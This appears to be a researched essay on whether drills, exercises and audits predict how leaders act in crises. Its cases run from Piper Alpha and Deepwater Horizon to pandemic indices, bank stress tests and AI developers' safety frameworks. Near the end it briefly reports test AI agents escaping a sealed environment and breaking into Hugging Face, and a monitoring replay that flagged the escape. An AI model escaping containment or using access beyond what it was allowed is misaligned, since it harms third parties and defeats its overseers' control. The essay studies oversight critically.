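*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people choose differently when the money is real. The researchers gave 20 volunteers £20 each and told them that a person in a nearby room was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. For each shock, a volunteer could pay up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 prevented it. Volunteers kept whatever they had not spent, multiplied by a random factor of up to ten. They watched the other person's hand jerk on a video that they thought was live but that the researchers had filmed beforehand. Another 26 people only read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do.

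The people who imagined the choice in the written version said they would keep an average of £1.53 of the £20, while those who faced it kept £12.52. About 24 of the 26 who imagined it said they would give up the whole £20 to spare the other person, but none of the 20 who faced it did. The researchers also asked 88 other people to predict the result, and 74% expected volunteers to be kinder when the shocks were real.

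A second experiment complicates the argument about real consequences. Fifteen people went through the same procedure as the first group, including meeting the other person and feeling a mild sample shock, but they knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept almost exactly as much as the people with real money. Because the groups were small, the true difference could be up to about £3.50 in either direction. Two versions with intermediate amounts of detail produced intermediate results.

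People therefore made the less generous choice even without real money at stake, when the imaginary version was detailed and step-by-step. This suggests that a realistic exercise could reveal more about leaders than sceptics expect, while a brief tabletop discussion may reveal very little. The Cabinet Office's advice to give senior people only the detail they need saves their time, but it may also make the exercise more like the written description. However, losing £20 matters far less than losing a career, and an imaginary version may not work as well when leaders could lose that much.

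FeldmanHall and her colleagues used different people in each version, so they could not check whether someone's imagined choice predicted that person's real one. Dries Bostyn of Ghent University and his colleagues tested this by telling participants that five mice were about to receive an electric shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Participants' earlier answers to written moral dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

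People who thought the mice were real also pressed the button more often than people who only imagined them. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* describes this as paying more attention to outcomes and less to absolute principles. Nobody stood to gain or lose money, so the experiment does not test cost, but it shows that people do not necessarily become more selfish when a choice is real.

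Emotion may explain part of the gap. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, which compares judgements about real and imagined dilemmas, points out that calm people are bad at predicting what they will want when agitated. Executives discussing a hypothetical disaster are usually calm, so they may sincerely say they would stop the plant and be wrong.

### Decisions under threat

Leaders under threat may also choose badly without weighing the costs. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that when something vital is threatened, individuals, groups and organisations take in less information, and control passes to fewer people, usually higher up. They argued that both effects push people towards whatever response they have learned best. They based this thesis on earlier research, much of it on stress, and did not collect new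 data.

Later experiments have supported only parts of the thesis. In *Group Decision Making under Threat*, Gladstein and Reilly (1985) put groups of business students through a management simulation. The groups used less information when threatened, but control did not become more concentrated. In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) found that people under stress became more willing to accept advice from their partners, including those of lower status, which is nearly the opposite of what the thesis predicts about control. These experiments might help explain why drills can fail to predict what leaders do in real emergencies, but both used simulations, so they have the same weakness.

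DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the literature and concluded that researchers still need to establish which kinds of threat make people rigid, and under what conditions. According to *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, rigid, habitual responses can work well, but they often fail against a large threat that nobody foresaw. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) suggests that training can help, as when airlines train junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen.

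If the thesis is roughly right that leaders under threat fall back on their best-learned response, supporters of exercises can argue that thorough drilling may make the drilled response the one leaders use. But a plant manager who has ordered a shutdown in five exercises has also kept the plant running on perhaps 3,000 ordinary days, so the manager's best-learned response is probably to keep it running.

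### Piper Alpha

The managers of Claymore and Tartan, two North Sea platforms, faced such a choice on 6 July 1988, when an explosion set fire to a third platform, Piper Alpha. The disaster killed 167 people, according to the UK's safety regulator, HSE. Pipelines joined Piper Alpha to both platforms and to a gas installation called MCP-01. BTW Media notes that each installation controlled its own production, so Piper Alpha's manager could not shut down the others, but their own managers could.

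According to a summary of the inquiry's findings on the blog moonmetrix, the first explosions cut communications between the platforms, and neighbouring platforms kept sending oil into the shared pipeline for about an hour. Stopping the oil would probably have made a difference, but faster action on the gas lines would almost certainly not have averted the disaster, because nobody could have emptied them in time.

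There was little time to decide. IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261* reports that three gas lines burst in succession. The line from Tartan burst about 20 minutes after the first explosion and released about three tonnes of gas a second. The line to MCP-01 burst half an hour later, and that explosion destroyed a rescue boat, killing two of its crew and six men they had just pulled from the sea. The Claymore line burst at about 23:20.

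Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought the managers of Claymore and Tartan had been reluctant to take responsibility for stopping oil production. This is the best support in the case for the argument about cost. A shutdown would have lost a good deal of money, and the manager who ordered it would have had to justify it if the fire had soon gone out. But the managers also could not reach Piper Alpha and may have believed its crew would control the fire. Continuing production was also their routine, and threat rigidity would predict that they would stick to it. The inquiry could not test what the managers would have done without the cost, so it could not determine which of these factors mattered most.

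The case also cannot show that an exercise would have failed to predict the managers' choice, because nobody seems to have rehearsed it. According to a NASA case study published in 2013, the managers had no training for an emergency on a neighbouring platform. Piper Alpha's own crew were supposed to hold evacuation drills every week but recorded only 13 in one six-month period, and they had not held a full shutdown drill for three years.

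Leadership failed on Piper Alpha too. The Los Angeles Times (1990) quotes Cullen's finding that nobody made a systematic attempt to lead the men to safety. Sixty-two survived, by jumping or by climbing down ropes and hoses. Cullen concluded that the usual way of selecting and training platform managers did not guarantee that they could make critical decisions under extreme stress.

The platform also had faults that its owner, Occidental, had known about. Staff kept the diesel fire pumps on manual during diving work despite a recommendation to change this (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990), and scale would have blocked many of the sprinkler heads anyway. Replacing the pipework was expensive, but managers could have made that decision calmly, years before the fire, and they had not finished the work. The minister told Parliament that, after the inquiry, the government asked operators to improve their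 drills, exercises and precautionary musters, in which a crew assembles because something might be wrong (Hansard, 1991).

### The night aboard the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon had to decide whether to disconnect the burning rig from the well, a more urgent problem than the oil spill covered by BP's unrealistic plan. Unlike Piper Alpha's crew, they had held drills every week. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) gives enough detail to compare what they had practised with what they did.

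| Task | What the crew had practised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Launching lifeboats | Lowering the boats and running their engines | Both forward boats reached safety |
| Counting everyone at the boats | Weekly musters, with many of the drilling crew staying on the drill floor | Panic, and no complete count until survivors were on another ship |
| Launching a liferaft | Moving the launching arm, but apparently not launching a raft | The raft left still tied to the rig, tipped over and threw people about |
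| Fighting a fire | A drill every Sunday at 10:30 | The fire team soon gave up, reasonably, because the pumps had no power |
| Shutting down engines after a gas alarm | No training in when to do it | Nobody shut them down before the explosions |
| Handling a blowout that forces everyone off | Blowouts and evacuation separately, never together | Confusion over who could order the rig to disconnect |

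The crew did best at the physical task they had practised most fully. Lifeboats and liferafts can be usefully compared because members of one crew used both on the same night, although the people in the raft were among the last ten to leave. The rafts were more exposed to heat, which accounts for some of the difference, but practice probably accounts for some too. This supports the view that drills predict how well teams carry out a familiar procedure.

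The fire drills had become routine. According to the record of the last one, held two days before the explosion, crew members were reluctant to wear their hot, uncomfortable hoods. The rig's senior manager added that people should treat drills as "the real deal".

Two people shared command of the rig. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well. The master, or captain, was in charge when it was moving and was supposed to take over in any emergency. Investigators traced this arrangement to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, contractors violated safety rules, U.S. inquiry finds* (2011) reports that the investigators called the result "command confusion".

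After the explosions, the supervisor of the underwater equipment came to the bridge and told the master that he was disconnecting. The master told him to calm down and that they were not disconnecting. The supervisor went to the control panel anyway, and BP's representative there told him to press the button. He pressed it, but the signal never left the panel because the system had no hydraulic power. About five minutes later, the installation manager arrived. The master asked him for permission to disconnect, received it and gave the order, then learned that the supervisor had already tried.

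Nothing in the Coast Guard's account supports the idea that the master refused to disconnect to avoid the expense of cutting the drill pipe and halting work on the well, and by then the rig was on fire. The investigators could not determine whether he was indecisive, lacked training or had failed to take command properly. He did not know that he had the authority to disconnect. His request for permission also fits threat rigidity quite well, because the installation manager was normally in charge while the rig was attached to a well. The supervisor's action does not fit it, because he took control just after his superior had told him not to.

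If the crew had ever rehearsed a blowout and an evacuation in the same drill, someone would have had to ask who gave the order to disconnect, which would have exposed the fault in the command structure. But the drill might still not have shown which of the people on the bridge would act without permission.

A faster order might not have saved the rig. The Chemical Safety Board (2016), a US federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found that the explosion probably triggered an automatic system for cutting the pipe and sealing the well, but that the system also failed. The Coast Guard also blamed a tour by visiting executives for distracting senior crew members earlier that evening. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* disputes this, noting that one visitor saw that something looked wrong on the drill floor and offered help, which a crew member declined.

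### Captains who leave and captains who stay

The master of the Deepwater Horizon stayed aboard after both lifeboats had gone. He let the raft leave without him, then jumped about 50 feet into the sea while two crew members were still on the rig. He came fairly close to following the old rule that a captain is the last to leave. The rule is useful for checking whether people do what they promise, because seafarers know it well and can die keeping it.

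Economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson examined how often people follow such rules in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (2012), using records of 18 shipwrecks over three centuries that involved more than 15,000 people. About 61% of crew members survived, compared with 44% of captains, 37% of male passengers, 27% of women and 15% of children. If crews had generally put passengers first, and women and children before men, the order would probably be roughly the reverse.

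These figures do not prove that crews were selfish, because sailors know the way to the deck and are often fit adults who are already awake and outside when a ship gets into trouble. The figure for captains also comes from only 18 ships, so it rests on very few people. A captain's survival is at best a rough measure of how well he behaved, since he can survive after doing everything possible for the passengers.

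Elinder and Erixson found that women fared better, relative to men, when the captain ordered that women go first. So a leader can get others to follow a rule that requires sacrifice in a real emergency, but everyone's endorsement of the rule beforehand does little to predict whether it will be followed. An executive who promises in an exercise to put safety before profit is endorsing the same kind of rule.

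### The Tylenol recall

Some leaders do accept large financial losses in a real emergency. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The company recalled about 31 million bottles across the United States, worth more than $100 million at retail. Its chairman, James Burke, later said that the FBI and the Food and Drug Administration had advised against such a wide recall.

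The recall was expensive, but leaving the bottles on sale would have lost money too. The deaths were national news and customers had stopped buying Tylenol, so much of the stock might never have sold. The poisoner had tampered with the bottles after they left the factory, so Johnson & Johnson could withdraw them without admitting fault, which is usually the hardest part of a recall. The company first withdrew particular batches and did not order the national recall until several days after the first deaths.

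Well-known accounts of the recall mention no earlier drill for product tampering. They do describe a series of meetings in the 1970s at which Burke asked managers whether they still believed in the company's Credo, a 1943 statement that puts customers ahead of shareholders, and told them to take it off the wall if they did not. Those meetings may have made the recall easier to agree on, but the managers were debating principles, and nobody recorded a score that could be compared with what each manager did in 1982.

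The same company behaved very differently in 2009. The subsidiary that made Tylenol had found a defect in some packets of Motrin, another painkiller, and it sent contractors into shops to buy them up without announcing a recall. The company had the same Credo but different managers. This time the fault was also its own, and the public had not heard about it. An assessor relying on the company's principles, or even on its Tylenol recall, would have expected it to be more open.

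The Tylenol recall shows that leaders sometimes accept a large cost. Others have done so since, including those at the AI companies that paused some of their work in 2026. But the Tylenol recall is famous because it went well, and Piper Alpha because it went badly, so neither case shows how often leaders accept such a cost.

### Tests that cost real money

An organisation can give a test real consequences by running it on systems that customers are using. Google has done this since 2006 in an annual programme called DiRT (disaster recovery testing). Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). Over several days, staff disable real systems or cut off offices to find out whether everyone else can cope. Organisers watch for harm to users and can call off a test that gets out of control.

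In one test at Google, a data centre had to run on its emergency generators for so long that it needed extra fuel costing six figures. Google had recently written a procedure for emergency spending, but the local staff never found it, and one employee offered to pay the whole amount with a personal credit card. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed this problem, because someone would have said "we'd order more fuel" and the group would have moved on.

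These tests have real but limited consequences, mainly for engineers and operations staff. Some scenarios deliberately remove senior people. In one, an imaginary earthquake cut off Google's California headquarters, and staff elsewhere had to manage without it. This is a good way to test whether the company can survive the loss of its leaders, but it doesn't show what those leaders would do.

The one decision with real stakes that executives make in such a programme is to allow it. They accept the risk of a genuine outage, and of having to explain to customers that the company caused it. This shows some willingness to risk harm in order to learn about problems. Unlike leaders in most crises, however, they can decide calmly and in advance, and they know that someone can stop the test.

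Researchers cannot ethically start a fire at a refinery to see whether its manager will shut it down, but managers fairly often face a smaller version of that choice when a gas detector goes off and nobody knows whether the alarm is false. Stopping work costs an afternoon's production, and the manager has to justify the loss to head office. A company could record these decisions, including whether the manager asked for permission and how head office reacted when the alarm proved false. Unlike an exercise, the record would show what managers do when stopping costs them something. It could still mislead about decisions in a disaster, when stopping costs far more, and managers who knew that head office was tracking their decisions might start to stop work just to look cautious.

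## Whether outside audits of preparedness predict performance

An outside auditor could ask how managers have responded to past alarms, but most audits cover things that are easier to inspect.

### What auditors can examine

At a refinery, an auditor would probably begin with documents such as the emergency plan, the exercise schedule and the list of people on call. These show that someone has thought about an emergency and decided who would do what. They are easy to check, but Alyeska's approved plan shows the risk of relying on them.

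An auditor could test whether a refinery is able to respond to an emergency by closing the shutdown valve, starting the fire pumps on backup power and calling the people on its emergency contact list at night. If everything works, the refinery could carry out an order to shut down, but the manager might still not give that order.

Records of past decisions, such as how a manager has handled ambiguous gas alarms, are better evidence of whether the manager would stop work in an emergency, because stopping work costs the company money. The company might hand over only the records that make the manager look good, so the auditor would also need to interview engineers whose requests to stop work the manager refused. The records are of little use if the manager started last month.

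Researchers have mostly studied audits of documents and capability, probably because few organisations let outsiders review their leaders' past decisions. The largest test so far involves whole countries.

### The Global Health Security Index and Covid-19

In October 2019, shortly before the first known cases of Covid-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which rated 195 countries' readiness for an outbreak on a 100-point scale. Assessors used publicly available information, so they could examine published plans and statistics more easily than working capability. The average score was about 40. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. The UK also ranked first for rapid response, three years after Exercise Cygnus had found its plans insufficient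 for a severe pandemic.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 mostly wealthy countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and testing up to 15 May 2020. Countries that ranked higher on the Index tended to rank lower in the pandemic, with a correlation of −0.41 between the two rankings. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the Index, came first. The United States came 32nd, the UK 35th, and the Netherlands, third on the Index, came last.

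Some of the data were poor. New Zealand's recovery rate came out at 124%, which is impossible, and the UK's at 0.45%, presumably because the UK was not reporting most recoveries. These flaws lowered the UK's rank, but they do not fully account for the result. On deaths per million alone, the United States, the Netherlands and the UK still ranked 29th, 31st and 33rd.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) also found in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million. The correlation was 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization.

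Timing may account for part of this pattern, because in the spring of 2020 the virus had hit some countries hard and barely reached others. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed the major European Union countries and the UK for longer. Early on, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55).

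### Why the death counts needed correcting

Reported deaths also make well-prepared countries look worse than they are, because countries with good laboratories and death registers count a larger share of their Covid-19 deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that high-income countries reported about 75% of their Covid-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. High-income countries also tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 mostly kills older people.

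The invented example below shows how much these differences can distort a comparison. Country A has a high score and an old population, and country B has a low score and a young one.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths per million | 900 | 90 |
| Share of deaths that the country counted | 75% | 10% |
| Estimated true deaths per million | 1,200 | 900 |
| Deaths per million expected for a population of that age | 2,400 | 450 |
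| Estimated deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Country B seems to have done ten times better than country A on reported deaths. Dividing each figure by the share of deaths counted removes most of that advantage. The corrected figures can then be compared with expected deaths, which are the number of people who would have died if each age group had died at the same rate as in a reference country. Country A had half its expected deaths and country B had twice its expected deaths, so country A did four times better.

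Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, applied both corrections to 183 countries. To deal with undercounting they used excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the normal number, and so include Covid-19 deaths that no doctor diagnosed. They then adjusted for age with this ratio, using the United States as the reference country:

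Comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ the sum, over all age groups, of (US Covid-19 death rate for that group × number of people in it)

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between Index scores and excess death rates was 0.11, close to zero. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess death rates. The association remained after adjusting for national income.

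Ledesma and colleagues later reported results after each adjustment, holding income constant throughout. Over the first 300 days, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with about 3% more reported deaths. After they corrected for undercounting, it was associated with about 7% fewer deaths, and after they adjusted for age, about 10% fewer.

A correlation of −0.39 is about as strong as those for the better hiring tests. By the same bell-curve calculation, a country in the top half of Index scores would have a 63% chance of being in the half with fewer deaths, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

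### Doubts about the corrected result

The corrected result depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they switched to estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, the association disappeared. For countries scoring below 40, the institute's estimates were generally two to three times the WHO's.

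Many of those countries have no reliable death records, so all three groups had to estimate deaths from other facts about each country. If some of those facts also affect a country's Index score, part of the correlation will come from the model itself. Ledesma and colleagues reply that the other two groups may rely too heavily on reported deaths, which studies in Africa suggest are about a tenth of the true number. Both concerns are reasonable, and only better death records could settle them. Three of the eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organisations behind the Index.

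*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) used the same institute's estimates for 177 countries and also corrected for undercounting and age. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government, trust in other people and lower levels of corruption predicted infection rates better. Researchers who share a source of data can therefore disagree, depending on which outcome they study and what they adjust for.

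Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, largely avoided the problem of missing records by limiting their study to 59 countries with complete monthly death counts. Higher scores again went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But the link weakened when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was not significant in either group. Both groups were small, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect. Even so, much of the Index's apparent success may come from distinguishing richer countries from poorer ones, which can be done without an audit.

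The Index's component scores are a better clue to leadership than the total. In the 2023 study, government effectiveness, a measure of how well a government makes and carries out policy, had a correlation of −0.60 with adjusted deaths. The score for exercising response plans had a correlation of −0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance. That score may be crude, since an assessor using public records can more easily tell that a country held an exercise than whether the exercise was any good. But the comparison fits the earlier evidence that everyday performance can be a better guide than performance on a special occasion.

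The United States had the highest Index score of any country but ranked 41st of 57 high-income countries on adjusted deaths. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this to states acting independently, official rules that slowed early testing, and mixed messages to the public. These problems had a lot to do with how leaders used the country's resources, so a list of those resources would not have revealed them. The researchers describe the Index as an inventory, not a model of how countries will respond in a crisis.

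### Banks that passed their stress tests

Bank supervisors assess capability with stress tests, calculations that estimate how much capital each bank would have left after a hypothetical severe downturn. The 2011 European test used the Core Tier 1 ratio, which divides a bank's best-quality capital (mainly its shareholders' money) by its assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones.

Dexia (2011), a Franco-Belgian bank, reported €17.0 billion of core capital at the end of 2010 against €140.8 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.1%. The European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test projected a ratio of 10.4% after two hypothetical bad years, more than double the 5% pass mark. Only eight banks did better, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*. When the results came out in July, the European Banking Authority (2011) recommended that banks below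 the pass mark present a plan for repairing their finances by 15 October. Dexia had passed, so the recommendation did not apply to it, but it needed a government rescue before that date. Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for the Belgian part of the bank.

The scenario had not included a government default, as City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* points out, although Greece had needed a bailout the year before. Dexia held a lot of debt from the euro area's weaker governments. It also depended on short-term borrowing to pay for long-term assets. The test measured capital, not whether lenders would keep lending, and a bank with plenty of capital on paper can still fail if it can't borrow.

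The test also could not show what the bank's leaders would do in a crisis, because it assumed they would do nothing. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update*, it assumed an unchanging balance sheet and ignored future business strategies and "management actions". This rule is sensible, because otherwise a bank could improve its result by promising to sell assets in a crisis.

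According to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011), the European Commission argued that the result did not discredit the test, because the market for government debt had deteriorated since July. That is a weak defence, since the test was meant to show how banks would cope if conditions got worse. Andrea Enria, who chaired the European Banking Authority, conceded that the test had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how it treated government debt. A second exercise that autumn required banks to hold extra capital against government bonds at their market prices, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Capital buffer exercise 2011* (2011).

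Dexia passed the stress test easily but collapsed that autumn. It would have passed even if the pass mark had been 9%, because the test modelled the wrong losses. This one case does not show that stress tests never predict anything, since most banks that passed did not need a rescue that autumn.

The American test of 2009 has a much better reputation. According to the Federal Reserve (2010), regulators examined the 19 largest US banks while the Treasury stood ready to supply any capital they needed. Regulators published each bank's results and told ten banks to raise a total of about $75 billion. Clark, a Federal Reserve official who worked on the test, told the Yale Program on Financial Stability (2022) that officials did not know how it would turn out. He thought that arranging a good result in advance would have massively undermined the test's credibility.

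Money and Banking's *Financial crisis the endgame* lists the test, the Federal Reserve's monetary stimulus and the use of taxpayers' money to rebuild banks' capital as three policies that were critical in stopping the crisis. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, noted that the authorities had taken many steps to stabilise the banks before the test began, so the test does not deserve all the credit.

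The US bank test's success does not show that its predictions were accurate. Regulators made banks fill the shortfalls they found, so nobody learned which banks would otherwise have failed. Like a good exercise, the test was useful because it exposed weaknesses and someone had the money and authority to fix them.

### Hospitals during inspection week

Inspectors who watch people at work may change what those people do. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, sends its inspectors without notice. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used these visits as a natural experiment. It covered patients at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 who were insured by Medicare, the public scheme mainly for older Americans. It compared those admitted during an inspection week with those admitted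 to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after.

The 30-day death rate was 7.03% for patients admitted during inspections and 7.21% for those admitted in the other weeks. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions during inspections. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% in the other weeks to 5.93% during inspections.

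The overall effect was small and barely statistically significant. But the hospitals did not choose the inspection weeks, the patients were similar, and the improvement disappeared when the inspectors left. Staff probably took more care while inspectors were in the building. The researchers could not identify what staff did differently, and separate measures of patient safety did not change significantly.

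Inspectors arrive unannounced, but hospital staff soon know they are being assessed, unlike staff in New York's mystery-patient drills. Inspectors therefore see something closer to maximum performance than to performance in an ordinary week. The larger fall at teaching hospitals suggests that some hospitals improve more than others during inspections, which would distort any ranking, although part of that difference could be chance.

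### Scores that become targets

Audits also change what organisations do between visits, so a measure that predicts performance well may stop doing so once people have a reason to improve their score.

Suppose 50 of 100 companies have leaders who would act well in a crisis. No rule requires a yearly shutdown test, but 40 of those 50 companies run one anyway, compared with 10 of the other 50. The test is four times as common among the well-led companies. A regulator notices this and makes the test a condition of a licence. Now 49 of the well-led companies run it, and so do 40 of the others, so it is only about 1.2 times as common among the well-led companies. The test hasn't changed, but most of the badly led companies now run it to keep their licences. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 article on monetary policy.

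European banks faced a similar incentive before 2011. The rules let them treat euro-area government bonds as risk-free, so a bank could raise its capital ratio by replacing business loans with Greek bonds, even if this put the bank in more danger.

Governments had only weeks to react to the 2019 scores, so attempts to chase higher scores cannot explain the Index's poor early record. They could affect later editions. Ledesma and colleagues present the Index as a list of capacities that countries can improve, and a government can publish a plan more quickly than it can train laboratory staff.

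The best defence of audits is that they still catch missing basics. In the invented example, one well-led company and ten badly led ones skip the shutdown test even when their licences depend on it. Failure is now ten times as common among the badly led companies as among the well-led ones, up from four times before the rule. Making something a target can therefore make passing weaker evidence of good leadership and failing stronger evidence of bad leadership.

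Hospital accreditation provides some evidence for this reply. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 15 studies in which accreditation improved patients' outcomes, five in which it had no effect and none in which it was harmful overall. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that 30-day mortality among heart attack and stroke patients in South Korea was lower after hospitals gained accreditation than before. Treatment may have been improving anyway, but hospitals that met the standards for patient care also had lower death rates than those that did not.

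The choice of auditor may matter less than having one. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, published in 2026, compared hospitals accredited by two American bodies on 24 outcomes and found a significant difference in only one, about as many as chance would produce.

The Index, too, predicted fairly well how countries would do at the basic task of detecting disease. In the 2024 study, countries that scored 10% higher counted about 11% more of their Covid-19 deaths, in relative terms. This estimate relies on the same disputed death figures, but it makes sense that an assessment of laboratories and reporting systems would predict how well a country counts deaths.

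### What a passed audit shows about leaders

If an auditor has only read the plans, a pass is good reason to believe that the organisation can produce acceptable plans, but it is almost no evidence of what the chief executive would do in an emergency.

Passing a test of equipment and staff justifies more confidence, because it means an order to shut down would probably work. This may affect leaders' choices indirectly, as the exercises in Manchester reportedly did. But a leader who knows the shutdown valve works may still not want to close it because of the expense.

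An audit of a leader's past decisions can justify a belief about how that leader will act, though mainly in decisions of a similar size. Nobody seems to have measured how well such audits predict conduct in a crisis, so the case for using them depends on how closely the past decisions resemble the one in question.

Leaders, whether of a bank or an AI developer, risk much more embarrassment when they let an outsider decide what to inspect and publish the results than when they hire a consultant to report to them privately. Agreeing to a public audit is therefore some evidence of openness. Leaders give better evidence when they let the auditor publish a damaging report they could still have stopped, because it is easy to agree to an audit before anyone knows what the auditor will find.

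## What AI developers have promised to rehearse

A company that trains powerful AI models can face a choice like that of a refinery manager with an ambiguous gas alarm. Staff may discover during training that a model has become dangerous, or after its release that customers can make it help with a cyberattack. Stopping the work or withdrawing the model could prevent harm, but it costs money and may let a rival get ahead. Since 2023, several of these companies have published safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also promised in their frameworks to rehearse for emergencies.

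### OpenAI's yearly drills

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a Safety Advisory Group of people from across the company would call for safety drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis", and a specialist Preparedness team would manage them. OpenAI used "drill" for any rehearsal of a fast-moving emergency. It hoped practice would build "muscle memory" and help the company settle on good default responses to some foreseeable scenarios. It also wanted to work out how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture".

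This last aim is unusual because most of the exercises described earlier tested whether staff could carry out a plan. OpenAI was proposing to test whether a company with products to launch would follow its plan at all, which is close to testing whether its leaders would make a costly decision.

OpenAI's framework recommended a minimum for drills but did not require it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, made the final decision on drills and everything else in the framework, although the board could overrule it. The people whom a drill might embarrass could therefore decide not to hold it. OpenAI did not specify who would take part or who would judge the results, and it does not appear to have published any results.

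The framework also contains two hypothetical cases that illustrate the company's procedure. In one, staff find a better way to prompt a model and forecast that the next model will reach the "critical" level of hacking ability within six months. The advisory group accepts the evidence and the chief executive agrees. Training stops until safeguards are in place, the board does not object, and an outside audit confirms that the safeguards are good enough.

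A drill based on this case would be easy to pass, because everyone has six months' notice and nobody disagrees. To recreate commercial pressure, organisers would have to make the evidence ambiguous, schedule the launch for the following week and have a rival announce a similar model on the morning of the drill. Someone should also play an executive who argues for launching, since a real company will probably have one.

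In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to require four separate groups to approve any risky decision, and to give each of them a "big red button" to halt work in an emergency. He cited the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not veto. If several groups can stop the work, safety depends less on how one leader acts, so it matters less whether a drill can predict what that leader would do.

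### What replaced the drills

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The tenth of the 12 changes listed at the back is "Deprioritize safety drills". The company said it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuous red-teaming, in which people or programs attack its safeguards to find weaknesses, and other checks on how well the safeguards work.

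There is a reasonable case for the change. OpenAI was releasing models more often than before, so a drill held each spring could soon be out of date, while red-teamers can attack a safeguard every day and find real faults in it. Some of OpenAI's example checks also cover how staff perform, including how quickly monitoring teams respond and whether reviewers act on a warning before serious harm occurs.

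But red-teaming is no substitute for a drill about business pressure, because it can show that a safeguard fails but not whether the chief executive would delay a launch because of it. OpenAI kept red-teaming and gave less priority to the one rehearsal it had promised that might have tested a leader's choice. It may still have held drills, since "deprioritize" does not mean abolish, but the new version no longer set a yearly minimum.

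In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new rules in California and the European Union. The framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff detect an incident, judge its severity, contain it, look for the cause and work out whether the law requires a report. The document mentions red-teaming and simulated break-ins to test the company's security, but no exercise of the response plan. OpenAI may exercise the plan without saying so. If it does not, the plan does not meet the Cabinet Office's standard that nobody should rely on a plan until an exercise has shown that it works.

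The closest OpenAI has come to publishing an exercise result is a software test. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing escaped from a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

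That would be a great improvement if it held for other attacks. But OpenAI chose an attack it already understood, so the replay has some of the weakness of an announced exercise. The replay also stopped at the alert and did not test what anyone would do next.

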